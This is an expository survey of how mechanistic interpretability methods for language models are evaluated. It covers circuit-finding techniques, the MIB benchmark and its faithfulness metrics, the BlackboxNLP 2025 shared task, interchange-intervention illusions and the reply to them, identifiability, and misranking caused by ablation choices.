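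Trained models come with no list of the components that really produce an answer, so researchers can't check a method's ranking against one. They can instead compare methods by how much of the model's performance each one's chosen components recover. This works for every method, whatever it computes, because each ends in a ranking or a selection. A researcher can take the top 1% of connections from each ranking, run the same intervention on each selection and measure the recovered performance. The selections must be equal in size, since the whole model always scores 1. The prompts, metric and ablation must also match, because changing those alone can change a circuit's score a lot. Researchers often introduced new methods with their own tests, which made such comparisons difficult.

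### Patching, gradients and masks

Exhaustive patching intervenes on each component or connection in turn and measures the change in the output. It gives the exact effect of each one alone, but requires a separate model run for each. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so patching all of them takes more than 32,000 runs per prompt.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together from gradients. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

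$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (a_u - a'_u)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original prompt and on a counterfactual prompt (a matched prompt with some details changed). The gradient is the rate at which the performance measure $m$ changes with the input to $v$.

The estimate is reliable only if $m$ changes roughly linearly with the activation. Suppose $m$ rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one, replacing it lowers $m$ by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two values. At 0.3 and 0.9 the slope is 1, and at 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 it is 0, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the difference of 3 between the activations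 gives an estimate of 1.2, which is much closer to the true effect of 1.

To learn a mask, the researcher gives every connection a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far it stays intact, then trains these numbers to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing as many as possible to 0. Unlike the other two approaches, this considers many connections at once.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

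*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark) holds the tasks, models, counterfactual prompts and metric constant so that only the method varies. Its tasks were chosen to include two that are heavily studied and two that are less studied.

| Task | Example | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 40,000 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | about 75,000 |
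| Multiple choice, with the answer in the prompt | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" | 260 |
| School science questions | "How does a tiger get stripes?" | about 7,500 |

Only the science questions require knowledge of the world, and the model answers even those by picking one of four letters. The circuit results are therefore indirect evidence about which method would best locate a fact such as the Space Needle's city.

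The four main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The researchers also trained a fifth model, a six-layer transformer, to complete names using a circuit they already knew. They kept back a private test set, whose name-completion prompts use names and objects absent from the public data.

Methods that select whole components need a fair measure of size. In *MIB*, a component counts as much as all its outgoing connections, and one of its 768 neurons would count as 1/768 of that.

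A single circuit size would favour whichever method happens to do well there. *MIB* therefore measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and draws a curve of faithfulness against size. It summarises the curve in two ways because researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes: some wanted the components that help the model answer correctly, and others wanted every component that matters, including those that work against the answer. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the summaries are

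$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - F(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better. The two metrics can rank methods differently, as in this invented example, which uses three equally spaced sizes and plain averages instead of areas.

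| Method | Score at 10% | Score at 20% | Score at 30% | Average recovery | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

Method A scores better on recovery because its overshoot at 30% offsets its shortfall at 10%. Method B scores much better on distance because both deviations count against method A.

The two summaries also evaluate different circuits. CPR uses circuits built by adding the highest-scoring connections first, which leaves out those with large negative effects. For CMD, connections are ranked by the absolute value of their scores, so the circuits also include connections that strongly reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

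The ten circuit sizes are very unevenly spaced, and the researchers calculate the summaries by joining neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines and adding up the areas beneath them. So the circuit that keeps half the connections determines 40% of the result, while the six circuits with 5% of the connections or fewer together determine about 7%. A method that recovered nothing until it included the whole model would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, and random circuits score almost exactly that in several of the tests. CPR and CMD therefore mostly reflect how large circuits perform, although published circuits often contain only 1% or 2% of the connections.

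### Rankings on MIB

The table gives the results for name completion in two models on the public test set.

| Method | GPT-2 CMD | GPT-2 CPR | Qwen CMD | Qwen CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Exhaustive patching | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
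| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

Across all tasks and models, integrated gradients had the best average on both summaries. The best version takes steps between the input embeddings of the two prompts and recomputes everything else at each step. A version that takes the steps separately at each layer scored nearly as well, but the compute it needs grows with the number of layers.

Exhaustive patching doesn't always perform best, which is surprising because it measures effects that the gradient methods only estimate. In Qwen its CMD is 0.49, closer to that of random circuits than to those of the best methods. One possible reason is that the researchers ran it on fewer prompts because it is slow. Another is that it tests each connection alone, so its scores can be wrong when thousands of other connections are missing. The second reason can't fully explain the result, because attribution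 patching also scores connections one at a time.

The learned mask shows how far CMD and CPR can diverge. A set of circuits that matched the full model exactly at every size would have a CMD of 0 and a CPR of 1. The mask comes close to this in both models, so it ranks near the top on CMD but well below integrated gradients on CPR. The two measures disagree more in the multiple-choice results for Llama. Integrated gradients applied to neurons instead of connections had the highest CPR there, 1.87, but its CMD was 0.33, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching on connections. This result is an exception to the finding *MIB* reports that circuits built from whole nodes do poorly on both measures.

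### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop on analysing language models invited researchers to compete on the benchmark. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from several gradient methods and a learned mask, which gave the highest CPR on name completion in GPT-2 (2.43) and Qwen (1.88). Another kept the usual gradient scores but resampled the training prompts and discarded connections whose effect changed sign across samples. This entry did especially well on CMD.

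Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the summary metric. Many entries also covered only a few of the models and tasks. There is further reason for caution about the size of the gains, because the results are from the private test set according to the captions, but the figures for the older methods match those *MIB* gives for its public set. The choice of baseline matters for the entry with improved selection, as its CPR on name completion shows.

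| CPR | GPT-2 | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 |
| Integrated gradients, as printed in the shared task | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 |
| Integrated gradients, private set in *MIB* | 1.89 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 2.04 |

Compared with the private figures, the entry ties on GPT-2, is slightly behind on Qwen and Gemma, and is clearly ahead only on Llama. The averaged scores are better than those of the older methods on both sets.

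In the shared task's second track, entrants tried to locate a causal variable, such as the country a city is in, within a hidden state. They submitted a location and a featuriser, which re-expresses the hidden state in new coordinates, and specified which coordinates hold the variable. Unlike in the first track, faithfulness here is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which replacing those coordinates with their values from another prompt gives the predicted output.

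If the prompt is "Paris is on the continent of" and the replacement comes from a prompt about Tokyo, replacing the coordinates for the country should leave the answer as "Europe". In a question about the country, the same replacement should change the answer to "Japan". Half the questions in this test are about the replaced attribute and half are about another one, so replacing the entire hidden state can't do well. In Llama, replacing the entire state scored 47% for countries, averaged over layers.

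In *MIB*, the best approach used supervision to learn a rotation of the hidden state and scored 58%. Selecting ordinary neurons scored 53%, and selecting features from a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands) scored 50%. In these tests, sparse autoencoders usually located the variables no better than neurons did, although they are popular because their features are often easy to label.

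The only team in this track raised the score for countries to 70% by adding non-linear functions while training the featuriser. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough featuriser can learn to compute a variable itself, and so find one that the model doesn't have. Probing classifiers have the same weakness. The simpler of the two entries did about as well as the more flexible one on this task, which is mildly reassuring. A convincing check would show that the method fails on a variable the model doesn't use.

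### Joint effects and soft interventions

Most of these methods score components one at a time, on the assumption that the highest-scoring components form the best set. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for the set directly. In one example, the prompt "The technician told the customer that she" could continue with "had completed the repair" or "could pay with cash", and the ratio of the two probabilities measures gender bias. They replace the activations of a set of components with those from the same prompt ending in "he", and the score $\ell$ is the relative change in the ratio. If the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.6, $\ell$ is 0.2. Because the activations are replaced in an otherwise normal run, $\ell$ isn't a share recovered and has no natural maximum of 1.

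In GPT-2 small, the score from replacing two MLP layers together differed from the sum of their separate scores by about −37 to +11. Components can interact because one feeds the other, because either is enough, or because neither works alone. But some of the difference comes from measuring a ratio. If two layers each double the ratio, each scores 1, for a sum of 2. If they act independently, replacing both quadruples the ratio, for a score of 3.

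The results for Llama-3.2-1B are harder to explain in that way. Yan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their individual effects and replaced the top ones together. The score was 0.450 with the top 10% of heads and fell to 0.366 with the top 40%, while the best of 1,000 random sets of that size scored 0.418. Heads with strong individual effects can evidently score poorly when replaced together.

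Testing every set is impossible. GPT2-medium has 384 attention heads, and there are more than $10^{52}$ ways to choose 38 of them. Yan and colleagues therefore allow partial replacements. Each component gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

$$\bar{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\,h_i + m_i\,h'_i$$

Here $h_i$ is what the component computes in the modified run, and $h'_i$ is its value from the counterfactual prompt. At 0 the component works normally, at 1 the replacement is complete, and at 0.5 it is half and half. Since the score now changes smoothly with each $m_i$, gradient descent can adjust all the numbers at once. It minimises

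$$\frac{1}{1+\ell} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1 - m_i)$$

The first term falls as the effect grows and keeps very large scores from destabilising the search. The second penalises the number of components in use. The third is zero when $m_i$ is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes each $m_i$ towards 0 or 1. The two penalties start small and grow during the search, so the search can explore freely at first. At the end, the method selects the components with $m_i$ above 0.5.

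Gradients can identify two heads that work only as a pair, with effect $m_1 m_2$. Ranking heads by their individual effects scores both at zero, because replacing either one alone does nothing. But when $m_1$ and $m_2$ are both 0.5, raising either one increases the effect, so the gradient is positive for both heads.

The comparison below uses GPT2-medium and WinoGender, a dataset of gender-bias prompts. Top-$k$ selection takes the $k$ heads with the largest individual effects. Greedy selection adds one head at a time, choosing the one that most increases the set's combined effect.

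| Method | Score with 10% of heads | Score with 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.23 |
| Top-$k$ | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.28 |
| Soft interventions | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 |

Greedy selection finds slightly better sets of heads, but Yan and colleagues report that their search is 229 times faster. Their search is also 1.76 times faster than top-$k$ selection in this comparison, although top-$k$ is faster on the two smallest models. With 10% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B, their method scored 0.366 on WinoGender against 0.450 for top-$k$, which contradicts their claim that it beats top-$k$ for every model and set size.

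The method also works on facts. In DistilGPT2, the smallest model tested, it found sets of MLP neurons that had a much larger effect on factual prompts than the sets found by top-$k$ selection. But comparing different kinds of component is difficult. When Yan and colleagues put attention heads and neurons into one pool, the search chose almost only neurons, partly because there are many more of them. It chose a mixture only after they grouped each layer's neurons into a single component.

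### SHAP scores and measured effects

Some methods avoid interventions during the search and explain a prediction by dividing it among its inputs. SHAP, one of the best known, gives each input its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether SHAP picks out the sparse autoencoder features that affect GPT-2 small.

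One experiment used SHAP to score how much each layer 7 feature of a language model contributed to the decisions of classifiers trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. It then strengthened each of 116 features inside the language model and recorded the change in the model's logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". The rank correlation between the size of the SHAP scores and the size of the measured effects was 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP did not predict the direction of the effects in either case.

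For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) far better than with the intervention measurements. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right, because they may share the same mistake. All three explain the classifier, while the interventions measure the language model, and a classifier can rely on features that the language model ignores. The weak correlations between SHAP and the measurements may be due as much to the classifiers as to SHAP.

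Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether scores computed for one sentence predict effects in that sentence better than scores averaged over many. The single-sentence scores appeared clearly better at first, but this could be only because they indicate which features are active. For example, a feature for horror films is usually inactive in a review of a romance, and deleting an inactive feature changes nothing. The single-sentence score reflects this, while the average doesn't. To control for this, they repeated the comparison using only active features. The table gives the correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect.

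| Classifier | Features compared | Scores for the sentence | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear | Active only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Neural network | All candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Neural network | Active only | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The advantage disappeared for the linear classifier and reversed for the neural network. Scores for the individual sentence still predicted whether a feature pushes towards "wonderful" or "awful" better than the averaged scores did, mostly because the averaged scores tended to have the wrong sign. However, the individual sentence's scores had correlations of only 0.14 and 0.09 with the signed effects.

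In a further test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

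### Methods that optimise the measure that ranks them

Several of the methods that did best in the comparisons above were optimised for something close to the metric used to evaluate them. The learned mask in *MIB* minimises the difference between the circuit's output and the full model's, which is nearly what CMD measures. The supervised rotation is trained on interchange interventions and ranked by its accuracy on interchange interventions. The search by Yan and colleagues maximises the same score they use to compare it with top-$k$ selection.

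The choice of ablation can have the same effect. All the circuit evaluations in *MIB* insert values from counterfactual prompts. On name completion in GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when its search also used those values, but 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with optimal ablation. The researchers expected this, because searching with counterfactual values most closely resembles the evaluation.

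Optimising the test is reasonable if the aim is a small circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour under that ablation. New test prompts then show that the result holds beyond the training examples, but not that it would hold under a different metric or ablation, because those stay the same. A high rank is therefore good evidence that a method finds high-scoring selections, and weaker evidence that it finds the parts the model uses. The latter evidence is somewhat stronger for integrated gradients, which match the learned mask on CMD even though they estimate the effects of single connections.

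In the small model, where the true circuit is known and scores can be checked directly, attribution patching ranked a true connection above a false one 78% of the time with averages, 77% with optimal ablation and 73% with counterfactual values. Counterfactual values therefore came last of the three, although they were the clear winner on CMD in GPT-2. Differences this small in one model prove little, but exhaustive patching, which came first on both summaries for GPT-2, scored only 28%, below the 44% for random scores.

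## Tests on constructed examples and known mechanisms

A high score shows that the chosen components can reproduce or change a model's answer under a particular intervention, but not that the model ordinarily uses them. To see how much high-scoring components can differ from the ones a model ordinarily uses, researchers have tested the scores on networks small enough to work through by hand, models built around a specified circuit, and language-model tasks with well-studied circuits.

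### A dormant pathway in a three-neuron network

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with one input $x$, three hidden neurons and one output $y$:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = -2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input. The first neuron carries the input but is causally disconnected. Its outgoing weight is zero, so no change to the neuron can affect the output. The second neuron is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third neuron passes the input to the output.

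An interchange intervention can replace a single direction in the hidden layer instead of a whole neuron. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $h_b$ the hidden layer on the base input and $h_s$ the hidden layer on the source input, the result is

$$h' = h_b + \big[(h_s - h_b)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, $h_b = (1, 0, 1)$ and $h_s = (5, 0, 5)$. For the direction $v = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the intervention adds $(2, -2, 0)$ to the base, giving $(3, -2, 1)$. The output is then $-2 \times (-2) + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5.

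| Direction replaced | Hidden layer afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron minus second neuron | (3, −2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row transfers the answer perfectly for every pair of inputs, although it leaves the third neuron untouched. The first neuron's value differs between the two inputs, and the intervention turns that difference into a change in the second neuron, which affects the output. In an ordinary run the second neuron stays constant, so this route carries no information about the input. An algorithm that searches for directions with a high interchange score will therefore not favour the third neuron over this direction.

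### Dormant pathways in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the name-completing task. In the published circuit, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which of the first two names to avoid, and the name mover heads in later layers read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups but has almost no role in the circuit.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search, which learns directions that change the answer when replaced. Makelov and colleagues used it to learn one direction in the hidden layer of this MLP and another in the hidden state after layer 8. They tested both on prompts that differed only in the order of the names, with a sentence template and names not used in the search.

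They also split each direction into a causally disconnected part and the rest. An MLP in GPT-2 has four times as many hidden neurons as outputs, so most directions in its hidden layer have no effect on the output it adds to the hidden state. For the direction in the hidden state, the disconnected part is the part that has no effect on the name movers' attention.

The table shows what percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each intervention removed, and how often the wrong name ended up with the higher logit. A removal above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

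| What they replaced | Logit difference removed | Prompts where the names swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

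Replacing everything the MLP layer computes with its values from the other prompt slightly strengthened the original answer. Replacing only one direction within the same layer removed almost half of the logit difference. In ordinary runs, the MLP's output varied only weakly with the order of the names.

In the most convincing check, Makelov and colleagues ran the search on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real MLP. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction found in the trained MLP did. A random MLP hasn't learned anything about names, so the search can evidently succeed even in a layer with no role in the task, as long as information about the names passes into the layer from the hidden state.

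They repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts that the model recalls correctly, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they learned a direction in an MLP's hidden layer at the last subject token and replaced the activation's component along it with the value from the other prompt. This often made the model answer with the other fact's object. Replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction eliminated the direction's effect.

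Interchange scores can therefore mislead anyone using them to locate facts, because a successful intervention at a layer doesn't show that the layer supplies the fact. However, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of prompts, and they suggest that the effect is strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. A direction that swaps Paris for Rome in one pair is much weaker evidence of a variable for "city" than one that works on landmarks it wasn't fitted to.

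### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search, co-wrote both the reply, which disputes the 2023 preprint by Makelov and colleagues, and the 2024 version of that paper.

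Their main objection is that a good direction can also have a disconnected part. In practice, hidden activations vary in some directions that later layers ignore, and a network doesn't have to avoid this. They demonstrate it on the three-neuron network with the sign of one weight reversed, which doesn't affect the argument. The third neuron is the correct answer there, but its direction splits into a disconnected part and a shorter connected part. Replacing only the connected part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct neuron appears to fail the check.

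That result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this part to length 1, and they claim that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. Working through the intervention shows that rescaling would make it smaller.

| Direction | Whole direction replaced | Connected part, reduced length | Connected part, length 1 |
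|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First neuron minus second neuron | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

With rescaling, the output is 5 in both rows, because only one direction in this network affects the output and the intervention replaces it completely. Without rescaling, the honest direction loses more of its effect than the dormant one. Neither version of the check identifies the third neuron, so the reply is right that a drop in the effect alone doesn't prove a direction is illusory.

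Looking for unusual activations doesn't separate the two directions either. Neither (3, −2, 1) nor (1, 0, 5) occurs in an ordinary run, because the first and third neurons are always equal. The neurons' contributions to the output in ordinary runs do separate the directions. When the input rises from 1 to 5 without an intervention, the third neuron's contribution rises by 4 and the second neuron's doesn't change.

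Wu and colleagues also object that the interchange accuracy for the MLP direction was at most 4.2%, compared with around 85% in their own work on Alpaca. They interpret the low accuracy as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues argue that accuracy is a misleading measure for a single component when several heads write and read the signal, and that removing almost half of the logit difference is a large effect for one MLP. But a researcher who required high accuracy would have discarded this direction, so the name-completing task is a weak example of how the method could mislead someone in practice. The objection is weaker for facts, where the interventions often did change the answer.

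In their longer preprint, also titled *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) consider another possible reading of the GPT-2 results. The MLP might contain two sets of directions that both carry the signal but normally cancel each other out. Replacing one set would then disturb a real balance. They find this implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair. The experiment with random weights supports their view, since training can't have produced a balance in a random MLP.

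The reply does not overturn the claim that these directions can control the output, or the evidence that the MLP doesn't ordinarily send the signal. Much of the dispute is about which of these findings should count as discovering a mechanism. Control may be enough for someone who wants to steer the model, but a claim about where a model stores or retrieves a fact is about how the model ordinarily works. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the hidden state, where information cannot bypass the intervention, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

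### Several explanations for one network

Wu and colleagues point out that the three-neuron network can be described in more than one way, much as $x - x + x$ copies $x$ by two different routes. In fact, infinitely many directions in that network have a perfect interchange score. A direction $v$ transfers the answer completely whenever

$$(v_1 + v_3)(v_3 - 2v_2) = 1$$

and the directions of length 1 that satisfy this form a curve through the third neuron. The score can't choose between them.

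Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence and stated assumptions allow only one value. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained small networks on logical functions so they could list every candidate explanation instead of relying on a search.

They examined two strategies. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts compute. Several circuits in the same network reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. In the second, a researcher starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for activations that implement it, as with interchange interventions. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different sets of activations.

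A small invented network shows how this happens. It takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Its four hidden neurons respond to "$a$ or $b$", "$a$ and $b$", "only $a$" and "only $b$". The network subtracts the second neuron's output from the sum of the other three and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

| Inputs | Total with all four neurons | Total with "or" and "and" | Total with "only $a$" and "only $b$" |
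|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each pair of neurons gives the right output every time when the other neurons are set to zero, so both circuits are perfectly faithful. Neither works if it loses a neuron. Yet the two circuits share no neurons and suggest different algorithms. One rules out the case where both inputs are 1, while the other detects two separate cases and combines them.

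The first circuit's output also has more than one interpretation. It could mean "'or' is on and 'and' is off" or "the two neurons disagree". These rules differ only when "and" is on and "or" is off, which no input can produce. An experimenter could force that state and find that the first rule is correct for this network, but the result would come from a state that never occurs in ordinary use, as with the dormant neuron above.

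Méloux and colleagues note that having several explanations is acceptable if a researcher only needs one that predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to manipulate it. Having several is a more serious problem for localisation, because two explanations that attribute the same answer to different pairs of neurons can't both be complete. Their networks were tiny, so the results show that this ambiguity is possible, but not how common it is in large language models.

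### Completeness and minimality

Stricter tests can rule out some of the competing circuits. Wang and colleagues tested their name-completing circuit for completeness and minimality as well as faithfulness. A circuit is complete if it contains all the components that contribute to the behaviour, including backups, and minimal if it contains no unnecessary ones.

To test completeness, a researcher removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model and checks that both respond alike. With $m$ for performance, $M$ for the model and $C$ for the circuit, the difference

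$$\big|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. For minimality, each component $c$ must make a substantial difference after the removal of some subset $K$ of the other components:

$$\big|\,m(C \setminus (K \cup \{c\})) - m(C \setminus K)\,\big|$$

Neither two-neuron circuit above is complete. If "or" and "and" are removed, the full network still gives the right output because the other pair remains, but the first circuit has nothing left. The circuit with all four neurons is complete. It is also minimal under this definition, even though removing some neurons alone, such as "only $a$", changes none of the intact network's answers. Removing "only $a$" after "or" and "and" does change one answer.

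Both circuits therefore fail the completeness test. Testing every subset is impractical because a circuit with 30 components has over a billion of them. Researchers have to sample subsets or search for ones that produce a large difference, so passing the test means only that they didn't find a counterexample.

Shi and colleagues turn similar requirements into statistical tests. Their equivalence test checks for preserved behaviour by testing whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on an example. Their independence test checks localisation by removing the circuit and testing whether the output of the rest of the model still carries information about the full model's output. Their minimality test compares the effect of removing each connection in the circuit with the effect of removing one from a random path added to the circuit. A connection that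 matters no more than the random one is probably unnecessary.

They also provide less demanding tests that compare a circuit with random circuits. Of six published circuits, those hard-coded into synthetic models matched the ideal properties, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The synthetic results suggest that the tests can recognise a correct circuit. But in the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes unless the data show a violation, so a small sample makes passing easier. Two different circuits could also both pass, so the tests do not solve the problem of identifiability.

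### Misranking circuits of equal size

Faithfulness is useful if it ranks better circuits above worse ones, even if it doesn't identify a unique mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it ranks them correctly, using pairs of circuits with the same number of connections or heads.

The tests used ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose circuits researchers specified in advance, and four language-model tasks with published circuits. In the language-model tasks, a model completes a name, gives a year later than a starting year (Greater-Than), completes the documentation of a Python function, or forms an acronym. The documentation task uses a four-layer transformer without MLPs, and the other three use GPT-2 small.

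The faithfulness score $F$ is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output probabilities of the circuit and the full model. Geng and colleagues negate the divergence so that higher is better, and average it over 100 validation prompts. They judge which circuit is better by a second score, $Q$, the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's. For Greater-Than, an answer instead counts as correct if the year is late enough.

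A pair consists of a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit $W$ according to $Q$. The faithfulness score misranks them if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

To separate the score's errors from those of search algorithms, they first made circuits by editing the known ones, replacing between one component and 75% of the components with others from outside the circuit and keeping the size fixed. They computed $F$ under three kinds of ablation, which replaced values with those from another prompt (resampling), with averages or with zeros. They measured $Q$ only under resampling. The table gives the share of pairs of edited circuits that the score misranked.

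| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For Greater-Than with zero ablation, the score ranked fewer than half of the circuit pairs correctly. In the misranked pairs, the circuit it ranked higher was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. No type of ablation was the worst for every task.

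The comparisons with the original InterpBench circuits are especially informative because the correct mechanism there doesn't depend on $Q$. Across the ten tasks, the score misranked an edited circuit against the original in 2.8% of comparisons under resampling, 4.7% under averages and 30.5% under zeros. In 364 of the 539 mistakes under zeros, the two circuits differed by at least five points in the share of the model's answers they matched. The original circuits match between 97% and 100% of those answers, so the edited circuit must have been worse in all 364 cases. A damaged mechanism can therefore score higher than the original under zeros. None of the 50 mistakes under resampling involved a difference of five points or more.

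### Misranking among discovered circuits

Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods on each task with 30 random seeds. The methods were attribution patching, attribution patching with integrated gradients, a learned mask, and ACDC, which removes connections one at a time. The next table gives the share of misranked pairs among circuits found by the same method in the four language-model tasks.

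| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Learned mask | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Most of the mistakes behind the 13.2% to 24.4% range under resampling were small. The misranked pairs had a median difference in $Q$ of 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 differed by five points or more. Each circuit ran on every test prompt three times, each time with values from a different prompt. In a task with one answer per prompt, this gives 300 answers, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers.

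This may also be why integrated gradients had the highest rate under resampling. Its name-completing circuits matched 98.1% of the model's answers on average and its Greater-Than circuits scored 99.7%, which leaves little real difference to detect. Reports of a misranking rate should therefore always include the size of the differences. On the InterpBench tasks, the rates under resampling ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, but the median difference was only 0.11 points.

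Changing the metric didn't remove the problem. Across all the methods, the rate under resampling was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for a difference in probabilities. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, counting each ablation separately, the circuit with the lower $Q$ scored better on all three metrics.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion, in which replacing signals outside the circuit also changes the inputs of the components inside it. Suppose a component in the circuit outputs $\max(0, s + c - 1)$, where $s$ is the information the task needs and $c$ comes from outside the circuit and equals 1 on every ordinary prompt. In the full model, the component therefore outputs $s$. Setting $c$ to 0 makes the component output 0 whether $s$ is 0 or 1, so a circuit that relies on it looks useless. A weaker circuit that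 doesn't need $c$ would score higher. Replacing $c$ with its value from another ordinary prompt would leave it at 1 and avoid this problem.

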